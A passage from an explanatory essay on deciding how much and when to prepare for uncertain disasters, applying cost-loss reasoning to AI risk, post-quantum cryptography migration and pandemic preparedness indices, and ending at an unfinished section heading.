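
American negligence law contains the same rule. On 4 January 1944 a group of barges broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose and nobody noticed the leak, so it sank with its cargo of flour.

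In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a federal appeals court case, Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B < PL. Dividing by L gives P > B/L, which is the meteorologists' rule in different notation.

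Hand applied his formula without numbers. He reasoned that the danger was greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that wartime traffic made careless work likely. Against this, he weighed the burden of keeping someone aboard, since a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and made the owner bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

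The court judged the owner's precautions and did not ask whether the owner had predicted the accident. The precautions that the law requires vary with place and time because the danger does. Under the same standard, an AI company could not rely on its safeguards having been adequate for a weaker model.

### When nobody knows the size of the loss

A court can find out what a barge and its flour were worth, but analysts struggle even to list the possible AI disasters, according to *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025). A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and what it costs, and only has to find out how often the drug causes it. Nobody knows as much about the effects of an AI-designed weapon. An analyst who relies on past losses implicitly assigns a loss of zero to anything that has not happened yet.

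The opposite difficulty arises when someone claims that the loss is practically infinite, for example because human extinction would prevent trillions of future lives. The cost-loss ratio then falls almost to zero, and following the rule seems to require every precaution against any possible danger, however unlikely.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, counts only people alive today. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. In Jones's central case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over a decade, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk every year for ten years.

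That is an enormous sum, but it falls to 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 0.5%. If the risk is 0.1%, the best amount is zero, because even the first dollar would buy only about 30 cents' worth of expected safety. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount was zero in about a third of them and at least 1% of GDP a year in 65%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a more demanding conclusion. Society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, it finds, even if the risk is as low as the AI scientist Yann LeCun estimates, and his estimate is the lowest among experts. But this figure is for a programme that removes the risk completely, whereas Jones assumes that much of it will remain. People who agree about the probability and the loss can still disagree about how much to spend if they disagree about how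 much the spending would reduce the risk.

### What caution gives up

The cost of a precaution includes the benefits that people lose because of it. Suppose a company could prevent the $100 million incident by delaying a model for tests that cost $2 million. If the delay would also cost patients and businesses $10 million in lost benefits, C is $12 million and the ratio rises from 2% to 12%, so a 5% forecast no longer justifies the delay. Users also lose trust after repeated false alarms, and *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* includes a penalty for that loss.

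*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) measures the burden of AI safety by the services that customers give up. It models a company that uses 50% of its computing power to make its AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. The model covers 18 months in which AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. If customers give up about two months' worth of normal service, and the company does much of the extra safety research early, the chance of catastrophe in the model falls from 75% to 51%. From a starting chance of 25%, it falls to 14%.

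The company could instead take computing power from capability research, which would delay better models. Gan finds that the cheaper source depends on how much of the company's computing power customers could use once that research is finished. The threshold is the same whether the initial risk is 25% or 75%. Gan assumes these probabilities rather than estimating them, but the result is useful because it identifies a decision that people with very different forecasts could agree on.

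### When others bear most of the loss

A company can forecast accurately and still prepare far too little if others would bear most of the loss. In the earlier example of an incident that would cost society $100 million, the responsible company might bear only a tenth of the loss. A $2 million safeguard would then have a ratio of cost to loss of 2% for society but 20% for the company. Even if everyone agrees that the chance of the incident is 5%, the company saves money by leaving the safeguard out, while society faces an expected loss of $5 million that it could have avoided for $2 million. If the safeguard costs $10 million, the company gains nothing by buying it even when the incident is certain.

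The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives reasons to expect this gap. Many AI harms fall on third parties, and companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are delayed or hard to trace. A company that invests heavily in safety may also fall behind its rivals.

The gap remains even if a company fully counts its own ruin. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two companies that a single disaster would destroy. Suppose deploying a powerful system costs 10, ruin costs each company 100, and the system has a 90% chance of being safe. The leading company will deploy if the prize for success exceeds (10 + 0.1 × 100)/0.9, or about 22. Counting the other company's ruin as well raises the minimum to (10 + 0.1 × 200)/0.9, or about 33. With a prize of 25, a leader that fully counts its own ruin would still deploy, even though the risk is bad for the two companies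 combined. The model also leaves out harm to the public.

Companies do not always neglect safety. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two profit-seeking companies always race if the danger is low enough, but a high enough danger makes permanent racing unsustainable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that companies competing to sell products built on another firm's AI model generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The model's supplier may invest too little because it does not receive the full benefit.

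Anyone judging a company's preparations should therefore apply the rule using society's loss, regardless of how much of it the company would bear. Preparations that make good business sense can still be disproportionately weak by that standard.

### Making companies carry the loss

Legal liability could bring the two thresholds together. If the company had to pay the full $100 million, its threshold for the $2 million safeguard would fall from 20% to 2%. However, a company with only $10 million cannot pay a $100 million judgment, and nobody could collect after a large enough catastrophe. Liability also would not remove every incentive to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides that incentive into impatience for future gains, disregard for the danger to others, and the prize for winning. Making companies pay for harm addresses their disregard for others but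 leaves the prize in place.

Compulsory insurance would help with companies that cannot pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurers would then insist on minimum safeguards against catastrophe. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a mutual insurer that would put the AI companies' own money at risk and have them review one another's incidents. But commercial insurers are pulling back from AI, as Allen (2026) describes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. The economics publication EconoFact points out that past data will often be a weak guide to the most important AI risks because the technology changes quickly.

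In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (August 2026), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit propose a way to start without those data. They want the US government to copy an exercise from its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires all but the smallest insurers in the market to estimate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced losses of more than $240 billion.

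An AI version would ask insurers to price disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Critics may object that an AI catastrophe could spread around the world and set off others, making it much harder to price than a bomb. Carpenter and his co-authors reply that insurers already estimate the damage from cyberattacks and other events that AI might cause. They add that people thought terrorism uninsurable in late 2001, and the existing programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. They also expect the exercise to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give less weight to implausible stories.

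The proposal would supply only part of what the cost-loss rule needs. The terrorism exercise covers the size of a loss but not its probability. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose that underwriters also estimate probabilities, working independently of the scenario writers, but the underwriters would have little evidence. Insurers are also best placed to estimate losses that their policies cover, and those losses would exclude much of the harm if people permanently lost control of AI.

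Even so, a rough figure for the loss can make the argument about probability much easier. Suppose insurers estimated the loss from an AI disaster at $240 billion, and a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year would prevent half of it. The safeguard is worth buying if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 1/120, or about 0.8%. If the insurers' figure is twice the true loss, the threshold rises only to 1.7%. Officials who cannot agree whether the yearly chance is 5% or 30% could still agree to buy the safeguard, because both estimates are above the threshold.

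## When to prepare if the date is unknown

Officials who agree to buy a safeguard can still disagree about when to start building it. When to start depends on the safeguard's lead time, the time between deciding on it and having it work. Suppose a safeguard takes three years to build. People are protected from the beginning of year four if work starts today, and from the beginning of year five if it starts a year from now. The delay makes no difference if the harm arrives before year four, when the safeguard wouldn't be ready on either schedule, or after year four, when it would be ready on both. The added risk from waiting a year therefore depends only on the chance that the harm arrives in year four.

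Take a forecast with a median twelve years away:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival (%) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 50 |

If the harm would cost 100, a 6% chance of it in year four is an expected loss of 6. If waiting a year would save only 1, perhaps in interest on the money, it is right to start now. In general, waiting a year pays only when

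saving from waiting > chance of arrival in the exposed year × loss

This is the cost-loss rule applied to a delay. In the example, waiting would be better only if the chance for year four were below 1%.

If an official waited nine years to start a three-year project because the median arrival date was twelve years away, people would have no protection from year four to year twelve. The chance that the harm arrives in those years is 38%, so the official would accept an expected loss of 38 to save about 9.

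Shortening the lead time from three years to two is also worth paying up to 6 for, because it would add protection in year three, when the chance of arrival is again 6%.

### Waiting to learn more

Waiting a year can also provide information. Suppose the safeguard costs 10, and there is a 40% chance that another year of research will show that nobody needs it. Waiting then saves 10 in 40% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 4.6, which is still less than 6. If the safeguard costs 20, waiting saves 8.6 on average and becomes the better choice.

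But the builders could work in stages. They could spend 2 on a design this year, keep to the three-year schedule, and stop if the research shows that the safeguard is unnecessary. Suppose this adds 1 to the total cost if they finish. Building in stages then costs 2 more than waiting, whether or not the safeguard proves necessary, and it removes an expected loss of 6.

Waiting for more research helps only if the research will settle the question in time. A year of testing may well show whether a particular filter works, but it is much less likely to show when AI will transform the world. Forethought's essay on broad timelines argues that this uncertainty will probably last until the change is upon us. By then, governments would have time only for their crudest options.

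### How long it takes to replace encryption

Governments have already had to prepare for a technology with no known arrival date. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects messages, payments and software updates. Nobody has built one, but governments and companies are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses methods meant to withstand it. The Canadian cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether an organisation is moving soon enough. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the years it needs to change its encryption, and z the years until somebody can break the old kind. Some of its secrets will leak if

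x + y > z

The secrecy period matters because a spy can copy encrypted data today and read it later. Adversaries are already copying data for this purpose, according to the NSA (2026), the US agency for signals intelligence and for protecting classified systems. The table below uses invented but plausible figures and assumes that the old encryption fails in twelve years.

| Data | Years of secrecy needed (x) | Years to migrate (y) | x + y | Latest safe time to start |
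|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card details | 3 | 5 | 8 | 4 years from now |
| Trade secrets | 10 | 5 | 15 | 3 years ago |
| Medical records | 25 | 5 | 30 | 18 years ago |

The hospital is already too late to protect everything, but each year sooner that it switches protects another year of new records. The card company has four years to spare only if the old encryption lasts at least twelve years. If twelve years is the median of the forecast above, there is a 36% chance that the encryption fails within eight years, while some of the company's data is still sensitive. If the company waits four years before starting, there is a 50% chance that the encryption fails while some of its data is still sensitive.

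The official dates show how long y can be when it includes developing a replacement. *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (NIST 2017), a timeline that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology still updates, dates the first conference on new standards to April 2018. NIST released the first three finished standards in August 2024 (NIST 2024). *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., October 2026) sets out which old standards organisations must abandon and what should replace them. Earlier that year, an executive order had moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030 (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Google has set itself a deadline of 2029, and new purchases for US national security systems must meet the new standards from 1 January 2027. If the federal programme finishes on time, it will have taken about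 twelve years from its first conference.

The earlier deadline matters even if no quantum computer appears before 2035. A federal secret that must last ten years, sent with the old encryption just before the 2030 deadline, is safe if that encryption remains unbroken until 2040, whereas the 2035 deadline would have required it to remain unbroken until 2045.

### The advice after Anthropic's results

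On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards. The attack is far from practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even against the weakest versions of the standards. One member of the group told Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough*, that it would need "a computer much larger than the observable universe". The group expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the encryption they use now.

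Two days later the NSA disclosed that AI companies had privately reported other discoveries, which affect some encryption already in use. It told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. It also said, in a joint statement with two other US bodies, there was no "immediate and widespread threat". NIST (2026) assessed the recent research and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

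The advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sounded different. Its chief technology officer responded to Anthropic's papers by telling organisations to keep to the recommended dates, including 2031 for high-priority systems (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). After the American warning, its chief executive urged organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated technology to go faster, but recommended a measured pace for most others. Mosca's inequality explains much of the difference. An organisation with long-lived secrets or a slow migration has a large x or y, so it should move first. The NSA gives priority to hardware whose built-in security checks are difficult or impossible to update, since a bad purchase today could mean replacing the whole device later.

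This episode is good evidence for judging preparations separately from forecasts. NIST began its work because of quantum computers, and nobody can yet score predictions of when they will arrive. When AI companies found weaknesses in existing encryption, the US government could respond by speeding up a migration already under way. If NIST had started only in December 2026 and worked at the same pace, its first standards would have arrived in about April 2033.

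But early preparation can commit people to the wrong measure. Anthropic said publicly that it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run. The review group recommends combining methods based on different mathematics, developing more alternatives, and designing systems so that operators can quickly replace any one method. An organisation that spent the past few years listing where it uses encryption and making that encryption replaceable will benefit from the work even if today's standards fail.

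### Hedging across many dates

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, wrote the essay on broad timelines. He defines transformative AI roughly as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years. He thinks everyone's range should be wide, because well-informed people disagree and most of them give wide ranges.

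Ord uses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will match top human experts to illustrate the danger of planning for one date. The forecast implies a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

Ord therefore recommends hedging. He argues that governments should put more weight on early arrival than its probability alone would justify, since that is when they would be least prepared. He also thinks they should support work that takes many years to pay off. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. He adds that different politicians, companies and countries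 may be in charge by 2035, so plans for a later arrival should not depend on today's leaders.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord observed that people working long before a danger find it hard to see which work will be useful, which is a reason to wait. But setting the direction of a new field and recruiting people to it are more useful when done early. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), his former Oxford colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for giving priority to risks that might come soon, because fewer people will have had time to work on them.

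Cotton-Barratt's argument can favor work aimed at early arrival even when early arrival is unlikely. Suppose researchers will have done 100 person-years of work on a danger if it arrives early and 2,000 if it arrives late, and that the benefit of one more person-year is inversely proportional to that total. An extra year then does 20 times as much good in the early case. If early arrival has a 10% chance, work aimed at it has an expected value of 0.1 × 20 = 2, compared with 0.9 for work aimed at late arrival. This result depends on many more people joining later and on today's researchers knowing what would help in the early case.

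Some people who work on AI risk say that most people in the field should focus on the next few years. They argue that plans for the near future can be more concrete, and that work done for early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work done for late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ord accepted that a near-term focus has some of these advantages but rejected it as general advice. He wants individuals to specialise while the community as a whole covers a range of dates.

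Specialisation also answers part of the objection that hedging spreads effort too thin. Suppose an agency has $100 million and could fund an emergency response team for early arrival or a new research institute for late arrival, each of which needs $60 million to function. If the agency splits its money equally, neither will have enough to function. It should fund one and persuade another body to fund the other. Somebody then has to track the combined work of all the bodies, which is harder for competing companies and rival governments than for a small community of researchers.

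### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Hedging by Ord's method still requires a probability for each period. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and his colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, lets analysts postpone assigning these probabilities. They start with several possible plans and use a computer model to test each one in hundreds or thousands of imagined futures. They look for the conditions that make a plan fail, change the plan to cope with them, and test it again. They aim for a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best plan for any of them.

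A common way to compare plans is by regret, which is a plan's cost minus the cost of the best plan for the future that happens. The table applies this to the safeguard that costs 20.

| Plan | Regret if the harm comes in year 4 | Regret if it comes in year 15 | Regret if it never comes and research shows this within a year | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the full project now | 0 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
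| Build in stages | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait a year | 99 | 0 | 0 | 99 |

Building in stages never leads to a large loss, although it is never the cheapest plan. Judged only by worst regret, it would be the better choice even if the chance of harm in year four were one in a million. The analysts therefore still need to judge whether that chance exceeds 2%, but they don't need a more exact estimate. The threshold is 2% because building in stages costs 2 more than waiting and prevents a loss of 100.

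In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can answer even this question for AI catastrophes. They argue that there is no useful set of similar past events from which to estimate such risks, and that forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If one adviser says 0.1% and another says 10%, the 2% threshold doesn't settle whether to prepare, but it may lead them to look for a cheaper first stage that both would accept.

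Regulators face the same problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma", because they can act too early or wait too long. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of how an early rule can go wrong. A law might classify all uses of AI in insurance as high-risk, even though some decide people's claims and others only turn scanned pages into text. New uses of AI will also appear that the law's drafters did not foresee.

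The dilemma is less severe for measures that produce evidence. If companies must report serious incidents, and researchers can study how criminals use AI, regulators learn which stricter rules they need. They can then attach the costly rules to a trigger, as companies do when they promise to add a safeguard once a model reaches a stated ability. But a trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to put the safeguard in place before the harm occurs. For example, if a security programme takes hospitals two years to complete, requiring them to start when criminals first obtain a dangerous model would leave them without its full protection for those two years.

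### How much warning defenders get

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, proposes a way to find that earlier trigger. The most advanced model usually costs more to train each year, but once one company has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Governments may therefore be able to keep a dangerous ability away from criminals for a while, but probably not permanently. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when the ability is widely available.

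To give defenders more time, she suggests that companies delay the wide release of a new ability and that researchers forecast or detect the ability earlier. Defenders should use the time to strengthen computer networks, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease detection.

Recent measurements show how short the buffer can be between closed models, which companies control, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that the best open-weight model for cyberattacks performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute had found that the gap for the models it tested was four months on short hacking tasks and up to seven on simulated attacks against whole networks. Through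 most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. For general ability, Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

Whether six and a half months is enough depends on how long the defence takes to put in place. A software company that can repair a flaw in six weeks has plenty of time. A hospital group that needs 18 months to replace vulnerable equipment would have to start nearly a year before the first closed model gains the ability. If the government persuaded developers to delay open releases by three months, the shortfall would shrink by only about a quarter. For slow defences, earlier forecasts are more valuable than delays on that scale.

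In April 2026 two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models trail closed ones by as long as Epoch AI estimates, anyone who started preparing then had until about October or November. AISI warns that it cannot tell from its own results whether open models will match those jumps, so the gap could be longer. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or if several threats arrive together. Her argument concerns people who misuse AI, and she is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

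### Resilience whatever the date

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier called for more work to reduce the harm an AI ability does once it has spread. Narayanan and Kapoor list measures they expect to help whichever view of AI's future is right, including early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against known threats. Most of these would be useful in 2027 or 2045, so the case for them depends very little on timelines.

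They also support some measures that would be harmful if their view of AI is wrong. They favour competition and the open release of models, which would prevent a few companies from gaining too much power but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They acknowledge this and recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Unlike a better alarm system, open release could do lasting harm if their view is wrong, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

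In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions on AI can give defenders only a few months, which they urgently need to use. They point out that automated tools have long found software flaws faster than people can. These tools were free to everyone, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems.

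Finding a flaw helps defenders only if the fix reaches users before attackers exploit the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Published fixes reveal where the flaws are, so the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it now gives attackers time to build an attack.

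Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have neglected resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and local bodies. They think the US federal government is bad at all of this. A president can restrict a handful of companies much more quickly. Their argument is a good reason to begin the slow work now, but it weakens their case against restrictions. If hospitals and power companies need years to improve their defences, a few extra months gained through restrictions may let some of them finish in time.

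### The cost of repeated urgency

Preparing early can damage an institution's credibility if nothing happens for years. In the forecast with a median of twelve years, there is a 77% chance that the harm does not arrive in the first five. An agency that predicts each January that the harm will arrive that year will therefore probably be wrong five times in a row, even though it was right to start building the safeguard in the first year. The people funding the work may have stopped listening by the sixth warning.

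Many news reports presented the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction, and Ord worries that if 2027 passes quietly, the public will dismiss everyone associated with the warning. An agency can reduce this risk by publishing its reasoning along with its request for funding. For example, it could say that it is asking for money now because protection takes three years to build and the chance of harm in year four is about 6%. Five quiet years would not discredit that statement, and the agency could publicly revise the percentage as evidence came in.

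Vague warnings can lead people to waste money even when the danger is real. The US government did not say which encryption the AI companies' discoveries affected. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that people without solid information were panicking, and that panic is a costly way to carry out a major computer upgrade. The government may have had good reason to keep the details from attackers. But a hospital that does not know which systems are at risk cannot tell which to replace first, and may spend money on equipment that could have waited until 2031.

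## How pandemic preparedness is measured and how the measures fared in COVID-19

Before COVID-19, public health researchers also argued over prediction and preparation. From 2009 the US government spent about $200 million on PREDICT, a programme that sampled bats, rodents, monkeys and people for viruses that might cause a pandemic. It found more than 900 new viruses. In 2018 some of the programme's supporters proposed a successor, the Global Virome Project, which would spend $1.2 billion over ten years to find most of the unknown viruses in mammals and birds. They estimated that there were 1.67 million such viruses, of which 631,000 to 827,000 might be able to infect humans.

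The biologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen replied in *Nature* the same year that governments should spend the money on surveillance instead. They argued that surveys of animal viruses would teach biologists a lot about evolution but would hardly help predict epidemics, because very few viruses ever spread widely among people and nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones will. They wanted health workers to monitor people who live and work close to animals and quickly sequence whatever made them ill.

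Even if a laboratory could correctly rule out 99% of the viruses that might infect humans, more than 6,000 would remain, far too many to develop a vaccine against each. Identifying a virus also doesn't guarantee that countries will prepare for it. Scientists identified Ebola in 1976, but it still killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2013 and 2016.

COVID-19 only partly settled the dispute. Virus hunters had warned for years about bat coronaviruses, but none predicted this virus or when it would emerge. US spending on prediction still proved useful as preparation. In January 2020, a Bangkok laboratory that PREDICT had supported used a test that could detect any coronavirus to identify the first confirmed case outside China.

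### How the measures work

Even without knowing which virus is coming, a health ministry needs to know how well prepared it is. It can assess documented readiness, meaning its written plans and policies, or tested readiness, meaning its performance in an exercise, an inspection or a real outbreak. The best-known pandemic measures rely mostly on documented readiness.

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the Joint External Evaluation in 2016. A country that volunteers for one first assesses itself. Outside experts then visit, question officials and agree a score from 1 to 5 on each indicator, across 19 areas such as laboratories, vaccination and emergency response. According to Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, the WHO intended the evaluation for tracking each country's own progress, not for comparing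 countries. Others have compared countries anyway, using a "ReadyScore" that averages the 19 areas on a scale from 0 to 100. The 96 countries in their data averaged 54, and a country needed 80 to count as better prepared.

Governments also send the WHO a yearly report in which they score themselves against the International Health Regulations, the treaty that requires them to detect and report dangerous outbreaks. These self-reports are cheap and cover nearly every country, but governments have a reason to score themselves generously.

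The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit produced the Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019. It is a readiness index, a score built from indicators of a country's capacity to respond. Researchers used public sources to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, such as whether the government had a national plan for health emergencies. They grouped the answers into 34 indicators and six categories, then took a weighted average. The table uses 2019 scores listed in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020).

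| Category | Weight | United States | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing the emergence or release of pathogens | 16.3% | 83.1 | 55.0 |
| Early detection and reporting | 19.2% | 98.2 | 36.7 |
| Rapid response | 19.2% | 79.7 | 58.1 |
| Health system | 16.7% | 73.8 | 45.2 |
| International commitments | 15.8% | 85.3 | 59.4 |
| Risk environment | 12.8% | 78.2 | 77.2 |
| **Overall score** | **100%** | **83.5** | **54.0** |

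The risk environment covers conditions outside the health service, including political stability, government effectiveness, inequality and infrastructure. The United States had the highest overall score in the world and Britain came second with 77.9, while the average country scored about 40. The 2021 edition weights the six categories equally, which would have changed the 2019 scores of the two countries in the table only slightly, to 83.1 for the United States and 55.3 for New Zealand.

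Averaging is a more serious problem than the choice of weights, because it lets a strong category make up for a weak one. In an outbreak, excellent laboratories are of little use if nobody acts on their results. *Determinants and typologies of health system resilience* (2026) calls the index "primarily descriptive" and points out that countries with similar scores may have quite different strengths.

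A newer measure, the 7-1-7 target, is based on how quickly people detect and respond to outbreaks. Tom Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and his colleagues proposed it in 2021. Health workers should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the public health authorities within one more day, and complete a list of first steps, such as sending investigators and confirming the disease in a laboratory, within another seven days.

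Suppose an outbreak begins on 1 March. A nurse becomes suspicious on 6 March, her hospital tells the authorities on 9 March, and they complete the first steps of the response on 14 March. The country has met the first and third targets and missed the second by two days, so its officials know to look at how hospitals report. Outbreaks happen often enough to repeat this exercise many times a year, whereas a pandemic may come once in a generation. But the exercise leaves out outbreaks that go unnoticed, and a country that handles small outbreaks promptly may still be overwhelmed by a large one.

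### The best-prepared countries seemed to do worst

COVID-19 was spreading within months of the index's publication, so researchers could compare the scores with what happened. Abbey and colleagues ranked 36 rich countries on their cases, deaths, recoveries and tests up to 15 May 2020. New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd and Britain 35th. Countries that the index rated highly tended to do worse. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated and −1 that one reversed the other. The data were rough, though, and included an impossible recovery rate of 124% for New Zealand.

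Haider and colleagues looked at deaths up to July 2020 and at how quickly countries found their first case. Once they adjusted for the share of people over 65, neither the index nor the ReadyScore helped predict deaths. Among the 26 countries that had reported a case by 20 February, those that received the most travellers from infected Chinese cities generally found their first case sooner, and the index's detection score added very little to that explanation.

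Baum, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found in *Explaining covid-19 performance* that, by October, countries with higher index scores still tended to have higher reported death rates, with a correlation of 0.35. They offered ten reasons, several of which concern politics. One is that the index measured a country's capacity to respond but not whether its leaders would use it. For instance, the United States scored well for training epidemiologists, but political interference kept its disease control agency from applying their science.

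### Three faults in the early comparisons

The virus reached countries at different times, so an early comparison partly measured luck. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed 20 European countries for a year and a half.

| Date | Correlation between index score and reported COVID-19 death rate |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
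| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates of the 20 countries in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later. The index had not changed, but the virus had reached the less prepared countries. But national income predicted excess deaths just as well as the index did (−0.71 against −0.69), so the scores may simply have reflected how rich the countries were.

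Countries with good laboratories also record a larger share of their deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) compared reported COVID-19 deaths with estimates of the true number. High-income countries reported about 75% of their deaths and sub-Saharan African countries about 9%. If two countries each lost 1,000 people per million, one reporting 75% of deaths would show 750 per million and one reporting 9% would show 90, so the better-prepared country's death rate would appear about eight times as high.

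The third fault was age. COVID-19 killed old people at far higher rates than young people, and countries with high scores tend to have older populations. In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), the researchers corrected for this by dividing each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without a pandemic, by the deaths it would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate:

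mortality ratio = excess deaths / sum over age groups of (US death rate × number of people)

Suppose the American death rate was 0.05% for people under 60 and 1% for everyone else. Two countries each have 1.1 million people and 3,000 excess deaths. The younger country has 100,000 people over 60, so American rates would produce 500 + 1,000 = 1,500 deaths there, and its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 2. The older country has 300,000 people over 60, so the same rates would produce 400 + 3,000 = 3,400 deaths, and its ratio is about 0.9. The older country has protected its people much better, even though the two crude death rates are identical.

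The 2024 paper applied the corrections one after another to deaths in the first 100 days after each country's first case. The figures are adjusted for national income.

| Death figures used | Change in death rate for each 10% rise in index score |
|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3% higher |
| Estimated true deaths | 7% lower |
| Estimated true deaths, adjusted for age | 16% lower |

Only the last figure is clearly distinguishable from zero. The corrections were enough to turn an apparent failure of preparation into a modest success.

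### What the corrected results can bear

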